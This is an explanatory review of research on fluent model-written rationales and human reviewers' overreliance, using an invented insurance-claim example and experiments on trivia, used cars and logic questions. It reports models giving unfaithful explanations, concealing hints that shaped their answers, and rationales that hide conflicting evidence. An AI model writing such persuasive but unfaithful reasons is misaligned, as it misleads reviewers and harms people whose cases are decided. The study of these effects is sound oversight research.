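# Fluent model-written rationales and overreliance by human reviewers

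## Model-written rationales and the review step they enter

A model-written rationale is the set of reasons a language model writes, in ordinary language, for a decision it recommends. Insurers, lenders, employers and benefit offices now use language models to propose decisions in individual cases, and many require a human reviewer to confirm or change each proposal before it takes effect. The reviewer usually sees the rationale while deciding. Researchers want to know whether reading it helps people notice wrong proposals or only makes them more likely to agree with any proposal, right or wrong.

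In an invented example, a householder files an insurance claim for $6,400 after water from under the kitchen sink ruined the floor. The file holds a claim form, eleven photographs, a plumber's invoice and the policy. A language model processes the file and returns a recommendation, the outcome it proposes for the case, which is to deny the claim. The rationale underneath is that the policy covers a sudden escape of water but excludes gradual leakage, the plumber noted corrosion, and the staining in the photographs fits long exposure to damp, so denial is consistent with the policy. The reviewer, a claims handler with forty files to clear that day, reads this in half a minute and finds nothing odd. The screen has one button to approve the recommendation and one to change the outcome. The handler clicks approve, and the householder gets a letter of denial.

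The plumber had written on the invoice, which the handler could have opened in another tab, that the corrosion was on a disused pipe and that the joint under the sink had burst. The recommendation was wrong, and the rationale left out the one fact that would have shown the error. If the recommendation had been right, the same half minute and click would have produced a correct letter, and the insurer's log would look the same.

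### Three texts a reviewer may see

The paragraph on the handler's screen can be produced in several ways. In the simplest case, the model outputs "deny" and then writes a justification. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is text that the model generates step by step before it answers. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a page of developer documentation, describes "internal reasoning tokens" (tokens are the fragments of text that models process) that help a model plan and inspect alternatives before it responds. Customers often see only a summary of the trace. Anthropic tells developers that the visible thinking text from its Claude models is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought". According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, developers receive an encrypted representation of the model's reasoning state and can choose to receive a summary as well.

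None of these texts necessarily reflects how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors behind an output and correctly describes how they relate, and it collects cases that fail this standard. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, and when researchers asked how, it described the method taught in school of adding digit by digit and carrying. The researchers had traced the computation inside the model and found that it also used something like a lookup table ("add something near 36 to something near 60"), which the model's explanation omitted.

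Traces written before the answer have the same weakness. In another experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers slipped a suggested answer into the question. Models usually gave that answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, about 39%. Barez and colleagues concede that hint tests may overstate the problem, and these are older models. Still, the fact that a trace comes before an answer is weak evidence that it produced the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for one that a model has fixed before its trace begins. A reviewer who reads a summary of the trace is one step further from the model's computation.

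*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is whether it seems coherent to a reader, and its utility, which is whether it helps the reader reach a goal such as an accurate decision. An unfaithful rationale can still be useful to the claims handler if it cites the invoice, because the handler then knows which document to open. A faithful rationale might describe exactly how the model misread the invoice and still persuade the handler. Reviewers can see only plausibility on the screen, and problems arise when they take it as evidence of faithfulness or utility.

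The rationale in the claim file is also one-sided, with arguments only for denial. A two-sided rationale would include arguments for paying as well.

### Overreliance, automation bias and perfunctory review

Overreliance means accepting a wrong recommendation. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) insist in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that it is a behaviour and not a feeling. Appropriate reliance means accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) add the opposite failure, under-reliance, which means rejecting a right recommendation. They also distinguish reliance from trust. A handler may distrust the model and still approve its recommendation because the queue is long, so a survey of handlers' trust in the system is a poor measure of how many bad denials they let through.

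Some researchers instead judge overreliance by the total, so that a person overrelies when they accept a larger share of recommendations than the share that is right. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses this meaning, but its own example shows why the case-by-case meaning suits the study of review better. Suppose an AI system makes ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person accepts seven. That is the right number to accept, but the outcomes depend on which seven. All ten outcomes are right if the person accepts the seven right recommendations, but only four are right if the person accepts the three wrong ones and four of the right ones.

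Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) credits the idea to a 1999 paper by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error it produces. An error of commission is acting on bad advice, as the handler who approves the denial does. An error of omission is overlooking a problem because the system didn't flag it. A handler makes this error by failing to notice that the file contains the wrong year's policy, because nothing on the screen drew attention to the date.

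Automation bias is only one cause of overreliance. A handler might check the invoice, misread the plumber's handwriting and wrongly uphold the denial. To better isolate the system's influence, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court-file review, counted as overreliance only cases where assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation and unassisted reviewers got the same point right.

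Perfunctory review is formal approval by a person who has not examined the case independently. Ben Green argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms work in practice as rubber stamps. Most recommendations may be right, so perfunctory review often yields the right outcome, which makes it hard to detect from results. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe a related problem in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. AI agents repeatedly ask their users for permission to proceed, and users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

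### Why a person comes after the model

Organisations have a person review a model's output for several reasons, and not all of them require the reviewer to be good at catching errors. Mitchell and colleagues list preventing harm, ethical priorities and legal compliance among the aims of oversight, and note that consultants recommend it as a basis for accountability. Someone has to answer for a decision such as a denial letter, and a reviewer who approves everything can still fill that role.

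The case for review as a safeguard depends on reviewers catching errors. Schoeffer and colleagues quote a common description of the person as the "last line of defense against AI failures" in fields such as lending and hiring, and point out that this assumes people can correct the failures when they occur. The law relies on the same assumption. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard on which every regime relies. The European Union's AI Act explicitly names automation bias, in a passage that *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns into a checklist for employers.

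The reviewer should catch many kinds of error, including facts that the model left out, as in the water claim, facts that it made up, and rules that it applied to the wrong circumstances. Mitchell and colleagues call inaccurate or fabricated content presented as fact "hallucinations", and add that long generated texts often have no single correct answer to check against. Reasons that the rationale conceals are the hardest to detect. Barez and colleagues warn that plausible legal reasoning can mask biases a model learned from its training data. A handler who reads one file at a time is unlikely to notice if the model denies claims from one neighbourhood more often than from another.

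### Counting right outcomes

Whether a rationale helps depends on what it does to two separate rates. Let p be the share of recommendations that are right. Let R be acceptance when right, the share of right recommendations that reviewers accept, and W acceptance when wrong, the share of wrong recommendations that they accept. W measures overreliance, and 1 − W is the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject. In a decision with two options, such as pay or deny, rejecting a wrong recommendation produces the right outcome. The share of right outcomes is therefore

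pR + (1 − p)(1 − W).

In a prediction-only condition, reviewers see the recommendation without a rationale. If showing the rationale raises both R and W relative to this condition, the rise in R adds right outcomes and the rise in W removes them. The rationale helps overall only if p times the rise in R exceeds (1 − p) times the rise in W.

In this invented example, an office decides 1,000 cases with a model that is right in 90% of them. The rationale raises R from 80% to 90% and W from 50% to 65%.

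| Invented example, 1,000 cases | Prediction-only | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 900) | 720 | 810 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 100) | 50 | 35 |
| Right outcomes | 770 | 845 |

The office gains 75 right outcomes but catches 15 fewer errors. A manager who looks only at the total will call the rationale a success. The break-even value of p is the rise in W divided by the sum of the two rises, here 15/25, or 0.6. Below that accuracy, the same change in behaviour would reduce the number of right outcomes.

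The total gives every mistake the same weight. In this example the rationale prevents 90 right recommendations from being rejected and lets 15 more wrong ones through, so it does net harm if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than six times as harmful as rejecting a right one. A wrongful denial of disability benefit may well be more than six times as harmful as a few days' delay to a correct denial. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) makes the same point about medicine, where a tool can raise average accuracy while more doctors abandon a correct answer for an incorrect one.

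The invented office would also have got 900 outcomes right with no reviewers. Its reviewers overturn more right recommendations than wrong ones in both conditions, so the office could justify employing them only if some errors do more harm than others or if somebody must be accountable. Schoeffer and colleagues reserve the term "complementarity" for cases where human involvement makes decisions better than those the AI system makes alone.

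Equal accuracy can also hide opposite behaviour. In a hypothetical case from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI system is right 70% of the time, and two kinds of explanation each raise final accuracy from 50% to 60%. With one kind, people accept only 30% of recommendations, all of them correct, while with the other they accept 90%, including every wrong one.

The formula has limits. When a decision has many options, such as the amount to pay on a claim, a reviewer can reject a wrong figure and substitute another wrong one. Outside an experiment, W cannot be calculated from the records, because nobody knows which recommendations were wrong. An organisation can estimate it by seeding errors, which means placing cases with known wrong recommendations in the workflow to see whether reviewers notice.

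### Earlier evidence from feature-based explanations

If a model is right more often than not, anything that makes people agree with it more, whether or not it is right, will increase the number of correct decisions. This undercut much of the early research on explanations. Before language models wrote fluent reasons, most explanations were feature-based, marking the words or data fields that had weighed most in a prediction. Several studies found that people made better decisions with them. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) reviewed eight such results and found that in every one the AI system alone outperformed the person and system together. For instance, in a test on fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, the AI 87.0% and the pair 74.6%. The explanations had led people to agree more with a system that was more accurate than they were, which doesn't show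 that they could tell when it was wrong.

Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the AI's accuracy to that of their participants. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. All assisted participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases. For the law-test questions, it was a written argument of up to two sentences that a researcher had prepared. These arguments are the closest thing in the study to a modern model-written rationale.

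AI assistance improved accuracy on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly increase overall accuracy further. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with confidence alone and 88% with highlights for the recommended answer. Explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether or not it was correct, so accuracy tended to rise when the AI was right and fall when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explaining the recommended answer improved accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong, possibly because its mistakes were easy to see and participants learned to discount it.

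The participants had better conditions for catching errors than most claims handlers have. They learned after every answer whether they had been correct, and on the review tasks they could not earn the top bonuses by just following the AI. Even so, only 2% of participants who worked on the law-test questions reported using the explanations to check the AI's answers. Bansal and colleagues suggest that checking a written argument on a hard question takes more effort than checking a highlight.

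*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with natural-language explanations, supports the same conclusion. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how participants saw the advice. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on whether participants followed advice also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

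## Theories of why a fluent explanation persuades

There are several competing theories of why a rationale can make people accept a recommendation, whether or not the recommendation is right. According to some, people react automatically to smooth text or to anything that sounds like a reason. According to others, reviewers decide whether checking is worth the effort, or their acceptance depends on whether the rationale makes checking possible. The theories give different predictions about which reviewers will approve a bad denial, and on which files.

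### Ease of reading

People seem to use processing fluency, the ease with which they take in information, as a cue to truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested 229 students with 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", shown on a white screen. Some were in colours that stood out, such as red, and others in paler ones, such as yellow. The students judged the paler statements true about as often as expected from guessing, and the clearer ones more often. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes text feel easier to process is likely to make it seem truer.

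Wänke and Hansen (2015) argue in *Relative Processing Fluency* that people respond less to how easy something is to process than to a change in that ease. When they and their colleagues repeated the colour test, clear statements seemed truer only if their contrast differed from that of the statements just before. If this holds for prose, the fluency of any one rationale should do little to sway a claims handler who reads forty equally fluent ones in a day. It should have more effect in a mixed queue, where a polished rationale follows a colleague's cramped notes.

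It is also unclear whether model-written text is easier to process. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) used a model trained on eye-tracking data to predict, rather than measure, reading times for 496 articles and their model-written rewrites. The rewrites had fewer words and slightly shorter predicted total reading times, but longer predicted times per word.

Polish may also persuade because good writing used to take effort, which made it some evidence of care. Readers may still treat it that way even though models now produce it easily. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) calls this the "Fluency Trap". In its experiment, 81 participants gave fluent false text an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They could not tell the two apart, but this may be because they did not know the facts rather than because the text was fluent. Training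 may make the problem worse. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, notes that people tend to rate answers that match their expectations above accurate ones, so training models on human approval can reward convincing text over correct text.

### Empty reasons

People may also respond to the form of a reason and ignore its content. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, proposed that much social behaviour follows scripts, such as complying when someone asks a favour and gives a reason. They tested this on 120 adults who were about to use a copier at a New York university. An experimenter asked to go first and gave either no reason, a real one ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and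 large if the experimenter had more.

| Share who complied | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

In a study by Langer and colleagues, an empty reason worked as well as a real one for small favours but had no effect for large ones. They had predicted this, reasoning that people start to pay attention to content when complying would inconvenience them.

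The evidence from this famous experiment is weak. Each small-favour group had 15 or 16 people, so the gap between 60% and 93% is a difference of five people. The statistician Andrew Gelman re-examined the data in a blog post, *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), after a business book retold the result as proof that "because" is a magic word. With both sizes of favour combined, compliance was 37.5% with no reason, 50% with the empty one and 62.5% with the real one, so content did matter. Gelman also describes a 1985 paper by Folkes, who used somewhat different wording and could not reproduce the result in two attempts. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a much weaker claim than the popular one.

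Approval is a small favour for a reviewer to grant, because it takes one click and mistakes mainly harm the householder. If this account is right, empty reasons would do the most harm in routine approvals, and reviewers would read more closely when they expected a wrong decision to cause them trouble.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to software. Thirty people used a mock diet app to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty explanations, such as one saying the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third saw real explanations, including how certain the system was. Nobody in the first group chose the salad, but four of ten did in each of the other two, and those two groups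 reported similar trust in the app. With ten people per group, the result is only suggestive. Choosing the salad was also not clearly a mistake, since the mother would accept it if it made enough difference to her diet.

A larger experiment went against the theory. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) asked 300 people in the United States to rate ten health statements before and after a supposed AI fact-checker called each one true or false. The fact-checker was wrong on half. Some participants saw only the verdict, some also saw an implausible explanation, such as a vague one or one about cats when the statement was about humans, and the rest also saw a plausible argument written by ChatGPT. If any reason will do, the implausible explanations should have moved people more than the bare verdict, but the two had about the same effect. Plausible arguments moved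 people further on average. Most participants had started out right on three of the five statements that the fact-checker got wrong. The majority switched to the wrong answer on all three after seeing the plausible argument, on one after the implausible explanation, and on none after the bare verdict.

Plausible explanations do not always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had participants guess whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Fewer participants followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none.

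### A sign of competence

Zana Buçinca and colleagues suggested in 2021 that people rarely judge each recommendation on its merits. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) summarise the idea in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*: people form a rule of thumb about how competent the system is, treat explanations as a general sign of competence, and stop checking its recommendations. The handler would approve the water-claim denial because the system always gives reasons, whatever they are in this file. If this theory is right, that trust should extend to recommendations that come without a rationale.

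Jakubik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that fits the theory that explanations persuade just by being present. Participants followed recommendations more often when they came with explanations, even ones with random content. Jakubik and colleagues' own pilot fits the theory less well. They gave 121 people without lending expertise a set of loan applications and an AI system that was right on eight of twelve. Participants tended to follow the system more when they saw the predicted profit or loss from each choice than when they saw how much weight the system gave each data field, especially when the system was wrong. If only the presence of an explanation mattered, both kinds should have had about the same effect.

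A poor explanation can also lower people's opinion of a system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that participants underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Perhaps people judge a system's competence by how good its explanation is, not by whether it gives one. This would have protected them fairly well with older systems, but a language model can write a well-organised paragraph for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Ibrahim and colleagues list citations, structured answers and a confident tone among the features that lead users to mistake polish for reliability. If people do judge systems this way, the length and tone of an explanation should affect their trust a good deal.

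### The cost of checking

Theories based on fluency, habit or a general impression of competence make overreliance look like a flaw in human thinking. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that it is a strategic choice, though often not a conscious one. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from a right answer. An explanation that makes checking much easier should therefore reduce overreliance.

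A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. Let q be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong, L the loss to the reviewer from approving a wrong one, and c the cost of a check that would reveal any error. The reviewer checks if

qL > c.

Suppose a handler thinks that one recommendation in twenty is wrong and would give up 30 minutes to avoid approving a wrong one. A check is then worth up to a minute and a half of the handler's time. If finding the right document takes four minutes, the handler won't look for it. A rationale that names the invoice might cut this to one minute, which would make the check worthwhile. But the same rationale might sound so sensible that the handler's estimate of error falls to one in fifty. The check is then worth only 36 seconds, and the handler approves without it. A rationale can therefore make checking faster and still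 lead to less of it. The 30 minutes also reflects only the handler's own loss from a wrong approval, which may be far smaller than the householder's.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument on 731 people across five experiments with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time named one of them. Some participants saw only this answer, while others also saw the AI's path, either highlighted on the maze or written out as a list of moves ("left, up, right").

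The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest, where solving the maze unaided was hard work. The written moves did not reduce overreliance at any size, presumably because tracing them through the maze was also laborious. They did not increase it either, which counts against the idea that people take any explanation as a sign of competence. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In a small exploratory test, the path changed colour wherever it went through a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

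The AI's mistakes were unusually easy to check for in the mazes. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall, so anyone who followed the path would find the mistake. The rationale in the water claim had no such visible fault because its flaw was an omission. A list of moves also differs greatly from a verbal argument, so results from these visual puzzles may not apply to written reasons.

### Whether the answer can be verified

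A reviewer may be willing to check an answer but have nothing to check it against. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They compare the path through a maze to the solution of certain hard problems in computer science, which takes a long time to find but is quick to confirm.

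Two explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let a reader check the answer. If the question is where Einstein was born, a highlighted passage from a trusted source that names Ulm is conclusive. Fok and Weld contrast this with a system that classifies a film review as positive and highlights its opening praise for the special effects, even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights may show exactly what led the system to its answer, but they do not show that the answer is wrong.

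To support the theory, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 published results. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. The combination did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did better when people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published. Two of the experiments used multiple-choice questions about long texts, yet Fok and Weld judged that only one allowed verification, apparently because one had a fixed rationale and the other an interactive one. Ratings by people who did not know the results would be a better test.

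Fok and Weld also describe a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest. They expect that showing the reader paths to all three exits would help, but that showing only the path to the recommended exit would not help much, because the reader could not tell whether another exit is closer. Similarly, if a rationale is one-sided, the handler can confirm that the plumber noted corrosion and still not know whether a burst joint explains the damage better.

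Some decisions can't be verified when they are made. Two loan applications can be identical in every recorded detail, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. Fok and Weld therefore object to using the outcome to judge whether reliance was appropriate. They would ask whether the person followed the system or their own judgment according to which was more likely to be right. The objection has little force for the water claim, because the reviewer can check the invoice. It is serious for forecasts of default or reoffending, because some of the approvals counted as overreliance are mistakes that even a careful reviewer could not have avoided.

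The theory also differs from a simple account based on the effort of checking. More time or higher pay should help reviewers catch errors that effort can uncover, but neither will help if the file lacks the evidence to settle the question.

### Rival predictions

Several of these mechanisms could operate at once, even in the same reviewer. An experiment can still separate them by pairing the same wrong recommendation with an empty rationale, a polished one, and one that points to the decisive document. The table lists the results expected under each account. Some entries come from the founding studies, and others are inferences from the mechanism.

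| Account | Whom a rationale should mislead most | On which tasks | Should length or tone matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading | People who cannot judge the content | Queues that mix smooth and awkward text | Yes, if they make the text easier to read |
| Empty reasons | People with little at stake | Quick, routine approvals | No, any reason will do |
| Sign of competence | People who judge the system as a whole | All tasks alike | Yes, if they make the system seem expert |
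| Cost of checking | People with little time or little to gain from accuracy | Hard tasks where the rationale does not make checking cheaper | Length yes, because long text takes more effort to check; tone only if it makes errors seem less likely |
| Verifiability | People without the knowledge or documents to check | Forecasts and judgement calls | Only if they make the answer easier to verify |

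## Experiments that add or remove the rationale

The simplest way to test the effect of a rationale is to have everyone judge the same cases with the same recommendations, but show the rationale to only some of them. Researchers use cases with known answers and ensure that a set share of the recommendations is wrong. They can then calculate separately how often people accept correct recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones.

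If a rationale helps people tell right recommendations from wrong ones, they should accept more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones. If it only makes people more agreeable, acceptance of both should rise by similar amounts. The timing of the advice also matters. In 20 of the 22 reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered on their own before they saw the advice. A claims handler usually sees the recommendation from the start, as participants did in most of the experiments below, so those experiments are a closer match for review work.

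### Questions people could not answer alone

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave each of 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers took the questions from children's books of odd facts and kept only those that fewer than half of a pilot group had got right. They registered their analysis plan before collecting data.

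Each question came with an answer from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants did not know this and never learned whether they had answered correctly. Some answers appeared alone, while others came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to web pages, or both. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer, right or wrong, was correct. Each participant saw every combination once.

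| What came with Theta's answer | Acceptance when right | Acceptance when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave no explanation, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the questions were chosen to defeat intuition. The acceptance rates are therefore a poor guide to other tasks, and the changes in them are more informative. Without links, the explanation raised acceptance by 11.0 percentage points when Theta was right and 4.6 when Theta was wrong. With links, the increases were 6.5 points for right answers and 8.7 for wrong ones. Averaged over both conditions, acceptance rose from about 70% to 79% for right answers and from about 73% to 80% for wrong ones, so the explanation made participants agree more often but did little to help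 them decide when to agree.

Participants also rated explanations without links as justifying wrong answers about as well as right ones, with averages of 5.51 and 5.52 on a seven-point scale. When a wrong answer had no explanation, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 27.6% when it had one. This may be the more worrying result for review work, since a claims handler with no further questions is unlikely to open the invoice.

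Kim and colleagues point out that Si and colleagues had already found that model-written explanations increase overreliance, in a small fact-checking study with 16 people per condition. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) found a similar effect in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, which used hard science problems and groups of 25. A one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 60.9% to 75.0% and of wrong answers from roughly 53% to 58%.

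### Judging the price of a used car

People answering trivia questions have little to reason with, so an explanation may be all they have to go on. Participants in the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had more to reason with. All 240, in Germany and Austria, had bought or assessed used cars, though none did so for a living. Each looked at 16 real listings, with photographs, mileage, equipment and asking price, and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the correct answers beforehand. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, gave advice on every listing and was wrong on four. Half the participants also saw its explanations, each at most two sentences long.

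People who saw reasons accepted 74.6% of the right advice, compared with 69.9% for people who did not, and overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0%. This is weak evidence that the reasons improved judgement, because each person saw only four wrong recommendations. The reported margin of error for the change in how much wrong advice people overrode runs from a fall of about eight points to a rise of about four.

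The way the researchers produced these rationales also made errors harder to spot. They asked the model for three verdicts on each car, one from the photographs, one from the written specifications and one from everything together. On half the listings, the photographs and the specifications led to opposite verdicts, but the instructions for the combined rationale forbade any wording that would reveal the conflict. A participant could read a tidy case for "reasonable" without learning that the same model, given only the specifications, had rated the car overpriced. The rationale in the water claim also hid a conflict of this kind.

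Some participants did see the separate verdicts. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they conflicted, showing them had almost no effect. The advice was right 75% of the time in both cases, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. Participants seem to have treated two answers from one model as independent evidence.

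Participants who saw the separate verdicts and the reasons accepted right advice 9.6 percentage points more often than those who saw only the overall advice, and overrode wrong advice 8.4 percentage points less often. The two changes are close in size, as expected if participants simply agreed more often with all advice. They still made more correct decisions overall, because overriding the model was about twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

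### Links and contradictions

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links, unlike explanations, both raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. With no explanation present, adding links changed acceptance from 67.2% to 73.4% for right answers and from 78.2% to 68.2% for wrong ones. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Invented or irrelevant links would presumably not have helped, and might have made wrong answers seem more credible.

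Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and participants clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. This is not a fair test, because participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Even participants who had opened at least one link accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Participants spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they clicked and 1.08 minutes when they did not.

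Links may have had some effect even on people who ignored them. When links were shown, these people accepted 75.8% of wrong answers, compared with 80.5% when there were no links. This gap could again reflect differences between people. But 29 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no links, and one called their absence "a red flag". A model that always supplies links would remove this crude warning.

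Contradictions were another warning that some people noticed. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained them. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, give a share of roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

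Kim and colleagues did not plant these contradictions, which appeared in only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the gap. No right answer came with a contradictory explanation, so it is unclear whether contradictions would have made people reject right answers just as readily. Seven times in ten, participants still accepted an answer that the explanation's own figures disproved. As models improve and their explanations contain fewer contradictions, reviewers will lose this clue, even when the recommendation is still wrong.

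### Visual puzzles and law-school logic

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) came closest to finding a rationale that works as its designers hope. Its experiments gave different results for two kinds of reasoning.

The puzzles showed a grid of nine panels with one missing, and participants had to work out which of eight options completed the pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: unaided, after seeing the AI's answer, and after also seeing an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but their confidence stayed at about 3.6 on a five-point scale. Adding the explanation raised their confidence to 3.81 but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%. These figures combine written rationales with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of the puzzle that mattered most to the AI, so they don't isolate the effect of prose.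 Participants had also just chosen an answer with the AI's choice in view, and people may be slow to revise a decision they have just made.

A further experiment assigned a separate group of 20 people to each condition. Each person received ten puzzles, four of them with wrong recommendations. Accuracy was 53.5% with the recommendation alone and 57.0% with a written rationale. Cohen and colleagues also measured recovery, the share of wrong recommendations for which a participant found the correct answer. This can be lower than the catch rate because each puzzle had eight options. Recovery was 16.2% for people who saw a rationale and 37.5% for people who instead saw the probability the AI gave each option.

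That gap was central to the first version of the paper, which described a "persuasion paradox" in which fluent explanations raise confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy. The first version reported highly significant differences in recovery, but its test counted a simulated policy as an extra group. The researchers had calculated that policy from the answers of one existing group. The revised version treats the policy only as a benchmark, and the differences in recovery between groups are no longer significant (p = .055). A deeper problem is that the groups did not judge the same cases, which is the first requirement of the design. Different AI systems supplied the recommendations for different groups, and the researchers chose ten puzzles separately for each group to keep the number of errors equal.

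For the logic experiment, Cohen and colleagues recruited 80 students, again in groups of 20, and gave each student ten questions from the US law school admission test. As with the puzzles, four recommendations in ten were wrong.

| What participants saw | Agreement when right | Recovery when wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With model-written rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
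| With expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read the model's rationale agreed with the model far more often when it was right, and they also answered correctly more often when it was wrong. They were the only group to exceed the model's own accuracy of 60%. Their gain in overall accuracy is large and unlikely to be chance. The gain on wrong recommendations is less certain, because each group made only 80 judgements about them, and the rise from 27.5% to 47.5% amounts to 16 more correct answers. No group worked without AI, so there is no baseline for checking whether one group of 20 students happened to be better at logic than another.

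The result is still surprising because an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues used questions from the same exam and found no significant gain from written arguments. Cohen and colleagues even took their expert-written explanations from that experiment. One likely reason for the difference is that the model discussed every answer option instead of giving a one-sided rationale. The prompt asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on what each option meant and how it related to the argument, along with the model's confidence in each. A student who doubted the recommended option could read about the other three, and the description of the right option may sometimes have been enough to reveal that it was correct. In the water claim, the equivalent would be a short note on the case for denial and another on the case for payment, which would mention the burst joint.

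### Which theory fits the results

Much of the contrast between trivia and logic comes from whether readers can check the rationale. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can check each step of the rationale against the passage. Someone reading about Brazil cannot check a population figure unless the answer includes a link, and links were the feature that lowered acceptance of wrong answers. Used-car prices fall between the two. The listing is on the screen, but the rationale cannot supply knowledge of what such cars usually sell for.

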